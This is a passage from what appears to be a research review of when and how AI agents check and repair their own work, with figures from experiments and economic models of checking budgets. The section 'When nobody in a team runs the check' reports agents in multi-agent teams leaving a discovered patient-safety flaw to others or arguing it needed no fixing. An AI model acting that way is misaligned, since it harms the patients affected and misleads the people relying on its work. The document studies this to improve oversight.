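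Better evidence on timing comes from experiments that hold the number of checks nearly constant. In *CheckVLA* (2026), a robot carried out long household-style tasks and could revise its plan as it worked. Revising when a monitor detected trouble, rather than at regular intervals, raised the average score by 3.9 points to 31.5, with about ten calls to the planner per attempt in both cases. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) likewise found that calling a large model at fixed intervals cost substantially more per task than calling it when a learned trigger fired. On web tasks of about ten steps, a check every three, five or seven steps often came too early or too late to be useful. Fixed intervals did better on longer tasks, where some checks were bound to come at about the right time.

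### Finding the steps where errors matter most

The operator can also work out in advance where errors do the most damage. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied workflows in which a planner divides a task among several model calls and passes results from one to the next. They used fault injection, a method from reliability engineering. They ran a workflow normally, then planted a fault at one step, reran everything after it and measured how much worse the final answer became. The average drop over many faults is that step's vulnerability.

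The planted faults imitated three common failures: misreading the instructions, losing part of the history, and producing a wrong output. Ro and colleagues based the frequency of each fault on an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail. Over more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, the last step was the most vulnerable, followed by the first. Later steps often corrected errors made in the middle, but no step followed the last one to correct its errors. Steps that combined results from many others were also more vulnerable. The resulting rule is to check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this rule gave more accurate final answers than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

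Planting faults measures how much damage an error does at each step, but not how likely the agent is to make one there. An operator needs both, since the value of a check depends on the damage multiplied by the likelihood. The method also doesn't count wasted compute. An error in the first step may be corrected later, but only after the agent has used many tokens building on it.

Ro and colleagues found that a more expensive check was not necessarily a better one. They compared five kinds, including self-review, review by a larger model, voting and debate. A single check could multiply the cost of an output by as much as 53, and in some cases the extra checking lowered accuracy, because repeated reviews introduced inconsistencies or conflicting judgements. The best check for the money also varied between tasks of the same general type. Ro and colleagues therefore trained a small model to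 choose the check with the highest value of

accuracy gain − λ × cost

where λ is how much accuracy the operator demands for each unit of cost. This is the value of computation with accuracy in place of utility.

Combining the two methods raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over running the workflows without checks. Checking cost 26.0% less than in a competing system that searched for good workflows by trial and error. The workflows ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model, so the gain may not carry over to current agents, which make fewer of the errors that checks catch.

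Sherlock also lets the agent carry on while a check runs. If the check later changes the result, the system discards the steps that depended on it. This cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 22% to 49%, depending on the type of task, but the discarded steps waste compute. If a check leaves the result unchanged with probability *m*, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the compute used on the steps taken during the check. This approach suits reversible work, since the agent may act on a mistake before the check has finished.

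### Detecting an error and repairing it

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well agents find their own errors and how well they repair them. The researchers ran ten models three times each on TerminalBench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Three language models read the record of each run and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right before the agent checked it.

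The agents started a check in 99.5% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. Their first round of checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions. These alarms were reliable, since 93% of the flagged solutions were wrong. A pass was much less informative, since 52% of the solutions that passed were right, compared with 32% of all solutions before the check. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they had correctly exposed.

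Across the ten models, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The accuracy of the first solution had the same correlation with final accuracy. Models that are good at the tasks write better first solutions and also fix more of their mistakes, so the correlation with repair rate can't show that using more compute for repair would help. Successful repairs also count directly towards final accuracy, which accounts for part of the correlation.

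Stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors (detection rate and final accuracy had a correlation of about −0.92), probably because the errors they still make are harder to spot. Detection therefore becomes more of a bottleneck as agents improve.

If a share *e* of first solutions is wrong, and the agent detects a share *D* of those and repairs a share *R* of what it detects, then checking corrects the solutions to *e* × *D* × *R* of all tasks. Improving either detection or repair therefore helps more when the other is already good.

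| Model | First solution wrong | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Gain from detecting 10 points more | Gain from repairing 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 70% | 24% | 2.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Average of ten models | 68% | 61% | 49% | 3.4 points | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 50% | 75% | 3.8 points | 2.5 points |

An operator running a weak agent should therefore concentrate on repair, perhaps by handing detected errors to a stronger model. With a strong agent, better detection would help more. The calculation assumes that newly detected errors are as easy to repair as the others, which is probably optimistic, and it doesn't include the resources either improvement would need. These scores also leave out the benefit of an agent reporting a fault it can't fix instead of handing over faulty work. When errors are serious, this may matter more than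 repair.

Attempts at repair can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied monitors that interrupt an agent when they expect it to fail. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without interruption, *r* the share of those that an interruption rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Interrupting changes the success rate by *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*, so it helps only if

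*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

If interruptions rescue 30% of failing runs and ruin 15% of successful ones, they raise the success rate only when more than 33% of the interrupted runs would otherwise fail. Interrupting every run would therefore add 7.5 percentage points for an agent that fails half the time, but subtract 3.75 for one that fails a quarter of the time. A more reliable agent needs an intervention that ruins fewer successful runs, as well as a more accurate monitor. In the paper's experiments, a monitor that rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time did not improve results, and made some models perform much worse. Even perfect prediction of failures would have added only 4 to 8 points.

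It can be hard to find where a fault began, because the decision that caused it may come well before the check that exposed it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses one model call to find the range of steps where the fault likely began and another to pick a restore point within that range, excluding points that have already led to dead ends. The agent's files return to their earlier state, but the agent keeps its notes on what went wrong. Each repair therefore takes compute for diagnosis as well as for redoing the work.

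Training can improve an agent's checking without increasing the compute it uses to run. Luo and colleagues had small models write solutions and a stronger model check and repair them, then trained the small models on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. The training raised the share of tasks the small models solved by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. On tasks that every version could solve, the trained models used 0.3% to 22% fewer tokens. They wrote more in each turn but needed fewer turns, so they reread their history less often. Their first solutions also became more accurate, by 5.5 points on average, so better checking accounts for only part of the improvement.

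### When nobody in a team runs the check

Dividing a task among several agents adds compute, but it can reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and assigned each to a coder. All nine ran on the same model, and the experiment covered five Claude models with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

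In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

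The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Team with a safety lead | Team with a safety lead and a safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +23 | +29 |
| Mythos Preview | +60 | +79 | +84 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote the safety document, which set out the requirements before the work began. Other arrangements were less reliable. Adding reviewers for each part, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety, and having coders report concerns to the manager did not consistently close the gap. A group chat helped with some models.

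To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every agent's record. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Agents sometimes left the problem to someone else or argued that it did not need fixing. After the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the single agent's average lead over the team fell from 24.1 points to 3.9.

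Attempting a fix was most strongly associated with safety, at 36 points, compared with 10 for testing. Discovering a problem without trying to fix it was associated with a lower score, partly because there was a serious problem to discover. These associations may not be causal, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the team structure but not the agents' behaviour within it.

The effect was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Single agents scored between 3 and 17 points above teams, depending on the model. A safety lead alone added only 1.5 points on average, while a lead and a document together added 8.5. Differences in testing and fixing explained about a sixth of the gap, and that share could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear how far the sepsis result extends to other work, or to models from other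 companies. Higher safety scores also had a drawback in both tasks, because the programs treated more patients in the sepsis task and attracted fewer views in the news task.

The sepsis task shows that nine agents can do less checking than one. Each coder could test its own part thoroughly, but no agent tested the whole program. Reviewers assigned to individual parts had the same limitation, even when told to consider the whole system.

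### What this means for evenly spaced checks

The square-root law for spacing checks predicted GPT-6 Astra's results well on chains of calculations, where Zhao and colleagues could check each segment perfectly and restart it cleanly. The law's assumptions fail in several ways for agents on longer, less orderly tasks.

The law assumes a constant chance of error. Self-conditioning and sudden derailment make errors cluster, so an early mistake does more harm than the law implies, and a check is more valuable when there are signs of trouble. The law also assumes that one wrong step ruins everything after it. In Sherlock's workflows, later steps repaired many errors made in the middle, which makes checks in the middle less valuable and checks at the end more valuable.

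Imperfect detection makes rollback less reliable. If a check misses 39% of wrong solutions, the agent may return to a saved state that already contains the fault, and retrying from there won't remove it.

Checking every fifth step may have done poorly partly because it checked too often, so the result doesn't prove that even spacing was at fault. An unchecked MiniMax-M2.7 agent solved 75.5% of tasks in an average of 46 steps. If each failure came from a single fatal mistake, the error rate would be about 0.6% per step. Based on the compute used when every step was checked, one check used about as much as two steps of work. Under the square-root law, the best interval would then be roughly 17 steps, or two or three checks per task. Checking every fifth step meant about nine checks per task, while checking at the end meant about two. A fairer test would give both schedules the same number of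 checks, as the robot and workflow experiments did, and run each many times.

Spacing checks evenly is still a reasonable starting point when an operator knows nothing about where errors occur, provided the interval suits the error rate. The operator should also add a check of the complete result. In a team of agents, the operator has to assign this final check to a specific agent and give it permission to fix what it finds.

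## Experiments: can models decide for themselves how much to check?

The theory assumes that an agent can estimate how much its next computation would improve its decisions. In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how much the model would check by fixing the number of samples, the steps to check or the threshold for a check. Other researchers have left more of that decision to the model, but most of their results are about how much models reason in general, and only a few are about self-checking.

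### Training a model on the value of its reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training. For a question *x*, its right answer *y* and a piece of written reasoning *z*, the reward is

*R* = log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*)

P is the probability that the model itself assigns to the right answer, so the method needs no separate model to score the reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises that probability, and γ is a penalty per token, set to 0.1.

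This penalty is large relative to the reward for accuracy. Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 90% adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the reward, which offsets the penalty for 11 tokens. Even a rise from one in ten thousand to near certainty offsets the penalty for only 92 tokens, and the trained models wrote about 150 to 170 per question. Most of their reasoning therefore probably had a negative reward. The training still worked because it only compared pieces of reasoning about the same question.

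In each of five rounds, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for every question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those that scored above the average for their question and trained the original model on them. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any reasoning that reaches the right answer, whatever its length.

| Model | Method | Accuracy score | Tokens written | Tokens on easy questions | Tokens on hard questions |
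|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4 | 223 | 128 | 195 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1 | 171 | 72 | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9 | 215 | 130 | 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5 | 146 | 89 | 139 |

The new reward cut the two models' output by 23% and 32% compared with STaR, and by 35% and 42% compared with prompting the untrained models with worked examples. Its accuracy gains over STaR are within the margin of error. "Easy" questions are those that a model could answer without any reasoning. The smaller model learned to save more on these than it did under STaR, but the larger one shortened its reasoning by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions, so there is no sign that it became better at telling when reasoning was needed.

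None of these models estimates the value of a computation at run time. Calculating the reward requires the right answer, which is available only in training, so the model learns a habit that suits the training questions. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents, for which the penalty for computation would also have to cover tool use.

Later work has mostly moved this decision out of the reasoning. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, propose a separate monitoring stage that assesses a task's difficulty before the model starts, because models that begin with a poor approach rarely recover. They ran no experiments. Others have trained or prompted one model to direct another's reasoning, and have tested these systems.

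### Dividing one budget among many questions

An agent on a long task also has to decide how to divide its compute among the parts. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models maths exams. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 questions, each worth a stated number of points, and a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The prompt gave the total budget but no running count of the tokens left.

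Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and gave them to seven reasoning models: five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The table shows what determined how many tokens the models used on each question.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
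| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions given substantial work (five open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Average score compared with an equal split of the budget | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order and ran out of budget. Harder questions did get more tokens in short exams, probably because a model that has started on a hard question keeps working on it.

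To judge which questions were worth attempting, Fan and colleagues had each model answer every question separately with a limit of 40,960 tokens. A question's value was its points divided by the tokens the model used, or zero if the answer was wrong. A 10-point question that takes 500 tokens therefore has four times the value of a 15-point question that takes 3,000. A model with good judgement would start with the highest-value questions.

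The models did no better than chance at choosing which questions to work on. In one set of 10-question exams with random points, 59% of the questions they worked on were among the most valuable, the same as if they had chosen at random. But 76% were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with the large budget. A single attempt is a noisy measure of how many tokens a question needs, which would lower the overlap with the most valuable questions. That noise can't explain why the models also ignored the points, which were printed beside each question.

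When easy questions earned the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average with the hardest questions first than with the easiest first. Most of the open models scored about the same either way, and Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards through the exam when the hardest questions came first. These models can therefore do some reordering, but not reliably.

Telling the models to plan their token use helped them spread it over more questions. In 20-question exams, the share of questions on which the open models did substantial work rose from 40% to 54%. However, the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models did not choose better questions to work on.

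On the longest exams, all seven models did worse than an equal split, which is about the crudest way to divide a budget. An operator with many subtasks may therefore get better results by setting a limit for each one than by letting the model decide. The comparison slightly favors the equal split, because the models given one also saw one question at a time, with no others to distract them. Fan and colleagues did not test models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They mention a training method, *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), that teaches models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, though the questions stay in a fixed order.

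### When uncertainty points the wrong way

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in many cases a model does not gain more from extra compute when it is unsure. The common shortcut of using extra compute whenever the model is unsure assumes that it does.

Li and colleagues ran three small language models as agents in six simulated environments. At each step, the agent could take its preferred action or call a search procedure. The procedure compared several options, usually by simulating what would happen next, and the agent carried out the one the procedure selected. They defined the benefit of a call as the difference it made to the final result, and compared this benefit with token entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

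| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Writing programs (APPS) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Shopping online (WebShop) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

A positive correlation means the search helped more when the model was unsure. In three of these four tasks, whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the model. A rule such as "search when unsure" could therefore help one agent and harm another on the same task.

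Li and colleagues explain the reversals with a two-source model. Sometimes an agent is unsure because it has several good options, and searching can find the best one. At other times it is unsure because it lacks information or has misunderstood the situation, and the search starts from the same poor information. Suppose the benefit of searching rises with uncertainty at a rate β in the former situation and falls at a rate α in the latter. If a share *p* of the agent's steps are of the uninformed kind, the overall relationship is roughly

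ρ ≈ β − (α + β)·*p*

When α and β are both 0.3, the correlation is +0.15 if a quarter of the steps are uninformed and −0.15 if three-quarters are. The share of uninformed steps depends on what the model already knows, so changing the model can reverse the sign of the correlation.

The reversals are well supported, but the evidence for this explanation of them is mixed. As an agent gathers information, it should settle its real choices, and its remaining uncertainty should increasingly reflect gaps it can't fill. On HotpotQA, the correlation fell as expected, from −0.18 in early steps to −0.44 in later ones. When Li and colleagues gave the agent the relevant evidence at the start, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as the model predicts. But it also rose, to +0.12, when they restricted the evidence, although the model implies that it should have fallen. They point out that the number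 of steps taken became a much stronger predictor in that condition.

Calibration, which makes a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, gives a better estimate of the error rate in the break-even rule. But even a calibrated agent may be unable to find or repair the fault if it lacks the necessary information.

Li and colleagues also claim that the value of computation can be negative even before its cost is subtracted. This doesn't contradict the proof that free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, which assumes that the reasoner can ignore the result. Their agent has no separate judgement with which to overrule the search, so the value is

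VOC = E[*V*(action chosen by the search)] − *V*(action the agent preferred)

and it falls below zero whenever the search tends to choose worse actions. In Plancraft, a crafting game, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 29.8% of attempts when it never searched. With a fixed budget for searches, it succeeded in only 16.3%.

Their remedy, DIAL, learns from experience which steps benefit from searching. For 50 practice runs, it tosses a coin to decide whether to search. Each time it searches, it tries both the search's choice and the agent's own choice from the same point and records which does better. It then fits a simple formula that predicts whether searching will help from features such as the step number and the number of available actions. The coin toss matters because a system that practised searching only on uncertain steps would never learn how searching performs on the others.

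DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model, compared with six methods that used fixed rules. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, it succeeded 43.8% of the time using 2.5 times the tokens of an agent that never searched. The next best method succeeded 35.7% of the time and used 5.8 times the tokens of that agent. When Li and colleagues reversed the signs in DIAL's formula, its success rate on HotpotQA fell from 95.2% to 58.2%.

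Running the formula takes almost no compute, which avoids the regress of deciding how long to decide. But the token counts leave out the practice runs, which an operator has to repeat for each new model and kind of task. DIAL also failed to learn not to search in Plancraft, where its 23.3% was still well below the 29.8% from never searching, so an operator should include "never" among the policies to test.

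### A controller that cuts reasoning short

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 4-billion-parameter controller model to supervise a reasoning model without changing it. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads the latest reasoning and either lets the reasoner continue or instructs it to be concise, skip to the essential steps, or stop and answer. The controller can't supply any part of the solution.

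The training reward puts correctness before economy. The controller supervises eight attempts at each problem. A wrong attempt scores −1, and a right one scores

1 + 0.5 × (longest right attempt − this attempt) / (longest right attempt − shortest right attempt)

where length is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote. A short wrong answer therefore earns nothing for being short, and the controller needs no token budget set in advance.

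| Reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Reduction in tokens written | Estimated reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% | 39% |

These are averages over four sets of maths and science problems, though the problems differ slightly for Qwen3-14B. Wen and colleagues trained the controller only with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, and it transferred to the others without further training.

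The token reductions count what the controller wrote but not what it read. The last column is a rough estimate that includes the reading. A model uses about as many arithmetic operations to read a token as to write one, so a 4-billion-parameter controller that reads everything a 7-billion-parameter reasoner writes adds about 57% to the reasoner's compute. This cancels most of the saving, though the same controller would add a much smaller percentage to a larger reasoner's compute. Savings in time and money should be greater than the estimate, because reading a token is faster and cheaper than writing one.

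The accuracy gains are less certain than the token savings. Wen and colleagues took the figures for unsupervised models from earlier papers with matching settings instead of rerunning those models. The 7-billion-parameter reasoner gained most on graduate-level science questions, rising from 32.8% to 42.4%. But a rival controller that they ran themselves reached 40.9% on those questions without shortening the reasoning, so part of the gain may come from differences in how the research groups ran the tests.

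Much larger models did this job badly without training. Wen and colleagues tested five commercial and open models as the controller, with the same four actions and the 7-billion-parameter reasoner. On AMC, a set of high-school competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna cut token use by 76%, but accuracy fell from the unsupervised reasoner's 73.5% to 53.0%. The best of the five, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 68.7%, while the trained controller reached 74.7%. The small controller had the same fault before training. On the hardest problems in the MATH-500 set, it asked for concise reasoning 87% of the time and let the reasoner continue less than 1% of the time, which rose to 77% after training.

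These results suggest that the ability to solve problems does not include the ability to judge when to stop, but that a small model can learn that judgment from outcomes. What it learns depends on how strongly its trainers reward using fewer tokens. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus for short answers, the controller cut more tokens and accuracy on the AMC problems fell to 59.0%.

### An agent that chooses its next piece of work

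Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent that decides during a long task whether to stop, start afresh, repair earlier work or check it. A controller makes these choices and hands the work to other copies of the same model.

In each cycle, the controller updates a short written account of progress, proposes next pieces of work, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the chosen work with any earlier results it needs. It doesn't see the budget while making proposals, so that it doesn't discard ideas too early because they would use a lot of it. It weighs the proposals in writing and doesn't calculate a numerical value of computation.

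Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single model call, after reading the whole history. Both agents had the same limit on model calls, including the controller's calls. The limit was 1,200 on ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program that it can run but not read, and 100 on the other tests. The table shows the staged agent's lead in points.

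| Model | Olympiad proofs | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.6 | +6.7 | +9.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +0.4 | +7.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 |

Several of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the staged agent would be very unlikely to lead in all twelve comparisons if the two agents were equally good. Its advantage depended on a large budget, because planning used calls that a short run needed for the work itself. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, the staged agent scored 56.6% and the simpler agent 62.7% when each was limited to 400 calls. At 1,200 calls, the staged agent scored 67.2% and the simpler agent 65.3%.

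The staged agent also used far more of its budget. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the staged agent used at least 89%, so it made about five times as many calls to score 7.8 points higher. The results show that the staged agent can make use of a large budget, but they provide little evidence about which agent is more efficient.

Even that ratio is an uncertain measure of compute, because calls differ in size. On the longest proofs with Opus 4.8, the simpler agent's history exceeded a million characters, while the staged agent's written account was thousands or tens of thousands of characters long. Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens or running time.

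Whether the simpler agent stopped too early depends on what it would have done next. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, raising the limit from 400 to 1,200 calls increased the simpler agent's calls from 376 to 768, but its score rose by only 2.6 points. Stopping may have been reasonable for an agent that had no good use for more compute. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the memory and the short written account together, so their comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

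### Evidence on self-checking itself

Shorter reasoning often means less checking, since reasoning models check their work as they go. But neither De Sabbata and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues counted the checks separately, so their savings don't show that models had been checking too much. Parts of the other experiments provide more direct evidence.

Fan and colleagues told some models that they could recheck early answers if they had budget to spare. The budgets were tight, so the models would usually have done best to ignore this advice. But in 10-question exams, the open models did substantial work on 57% of the questions with the advice, compared with 61% without it. The difference is small, and it doesn't show whether rechecking improved the answers.

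Dahal and colleagues measured how well their agents could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Each worker rated its confidence in its own answer, and a controller running the same model later reviewed the answer afresh and gave a verdict. When one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's olympiad proofs was correct and another was wrong, the workers' confidence ranked the correct one higher only 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. An agent that used the workers' confidence to choose which of these proofs to check would therefore be choosing almost at random. The gap between the two measures was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it nearly vanished for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

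Good verdicts did not always lead to good final choices. With GPT-5.5 on the visual puzzles, the staged agent's choice beat a random pick from its final candidates by 11 points, compared with 3 for the simpler agent. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro on LongCoT-mini, the simpler agent chose slightly better. Much of the staged agent's advantage came before the final choice, because more of its runs contained a right answer. For Gemini's proofs, the share of runs containing one rose by 20 points.

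The staged agent led on LongCoT-mini except on chess problems. In a preliminary look at the chess runs, Dahal and colleagues found that further checking and elaboration had led the agent away from correct answers. The same happened to Dip and colleagues' model on everyday-knowledge questions.

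## Economic models: who pays for errors, and what competition does to checking

Even an agent that judged perfectly when to check would work within a budget set by the firm that runs it. The firm weighs the cost of a check against the losses it expects to bear itself. Economists have modelled how far the resulting amount of checking differs from what would be best for everyone, and how competition between firms affects it.

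### How the firm's share of the loss changes the amount of checking

Consider an illustrative case with made-up numbers. If nobody checks an agent's work, its mistakes cause an expected loss of *H*. Buying *m* units of checking reduces this to *H*·e^(−*am*), where *a* measures how effective each unit is. Each unit costs 1, so the remaining loss and the cost of checking add up to

*H*·e^(−*am*) + *m*

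Another unit is worth buying as long as it reduces the loss by more than it costs. The total is therefore lowest at

*m*\* = ln(*aH*)/*a*

or at zero if *aH* is 1 or less. With *a* = 0.5 and *H* = 100, the best amount is about 7.8 units. A firm that bears only part of the loss does the same calculation with a smaller *H*.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Units of checking it buys | Expected loss that remains, for everyone | Remaining loss plus cost of checking |
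|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 4 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 20 | 23.2 |
| 2% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first few units of checking prevent most of the harm, so a firm that bears half of the loss does nearly as well as one that bears all of it. But a firm that bears only 10% leaves ten times as much expected harm as it should, and one that bears 2% does not check at all.

This gap stays the same when the work is more dangerous. If *H* rises to 10,000, the firm that bears 10% of the loss does 12.4 units of checking when the best amount is 17.0, so it still falls 4.6 units short and leaves an expected loss of 20. Blind spots increase the expected loss but barely change the best amount of checking. At the original *H*, if the checks can never catch a tenth of the faults, the best amount falls only from 7.8 to 7.6 units, but the remaining expected loss rises from 2 to 12.

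### When the person checking does not bear the full loss

A similar conflict can arise inside a single organisation. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and check the result. The institution sees only whether the task succeeds. If the worker delegates the task and puts effort *s* into checking, the probability of success is

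*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ)·*D*(*s*)·*p*_w

where *p*ₐ and *p*_w are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right, and *D*(*s*) is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. After catching an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker and the institution both gain from success and lose from failure, but the institution has more at stake and feels only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

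In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's costs. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 and checking with full effort costs 1, the formulas give the following results for two workers who differ only in how well they spot errors.

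| AI errors the worker would catch with full effort | What the worker chooses | Worker's gain over doing the task by hand | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Delegate without checking | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 50% | Delegate, check with 67% of full effort and catch 40% of errors | +1.55 | +0.59 |

The worker who is poor at spotting errors makes a reasonable choice that harms the institution. The better checker helps the institution, but checking with full effort would help more, raising the institution's gain to 1.13. If the institution can observe the checking, a reward of 0.3 per unit of effort would be enough to get full effort from this worker, and the institution would still gain 0.83 after paying it. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more workers to check, though the effect depends on the worker's ability.

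A better AI system can also leave the institution worse off. One example is a faster worker who is very poor at spotting errors and can do the task by hand at a cost of 1.25. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, delegating would save the worker 1.25 but lose them 1.4 through extra failures, so they do the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss from extra failures falls to 0.7 and the worker delegates without checking. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the institution is worse off by about 0.9. The worker switches abruptly because their gain is proportional to the amount they delegate, so they do best by delegating everything or nothing.

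Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases to show how an institution could estimate the model's parameters. Working alone, the clinician got 17 cases entirely right and the AI got 14. With the AI, the clinician got 15 entirely right and took about a third less time. The two-case difference isn't evidence that the AI lowered accuracy, but the time saved shows why a worker might accept a somewhat worse result.

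The checkers in this model are people, but the same conflict exists between a firm that runs an agent and a customer who relies on its work. The firm saves compute by skipping a check, and the customer may bear most of the loss from a missed error. The model leaves out false alarms, so it probably overstates how much checking is best for the institution.

### Paying for verification or for a better model

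An operator that wants fewer errors can also pay for a more capable model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compares a small model that receives a bonus for verified success with a large model that receives none. The bonus is meant to make the small model put in more effort, which the operator can't observe directly.

High effort costs the agent *c* and raises the small model's chance of success from *p*_S to *p*_S + Δ. The operator verifies a result with probability *s* and pays only for verified success, so the bonus must be at least *c*/(*s*Δ) to make the effort worthwhile for the agent. Su assumes that the operator never offers a bonus larger than *v*, the value of the task. If *k*_S and *k*_L are the costs of running the two models and *p*_L is the large model's chance of success, the small model with a bonus is the better choice when *v* is at least

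*V*\* = max{ *c*/(*s*Δ), [*k*_S − *k*_L + (*c*/Δ)·(*p*_S + Δ)] / (*p*_S + Δ − *p*_L) }

This holds as long as the small model at high effort succeeds more often than the large one. Otherwise, according to the theorem, the large model is better at any value of *v*.

Suppose effort costs 1 and raises the small model's success rate from 60% to 90%, while the large model succeeds 80% of the time. Running the small model costs 1, and running the large one costs 3. An operator that verifies at least a third of results should use the small model for tasks worth 10 or more. If it verifies only a tenth, the necessary bonus is so large that the threshold rises to 33. For a task worth 20, an operator should therefore use the small model if it verifies a third of results, but the large model if it verifies only a tenth.

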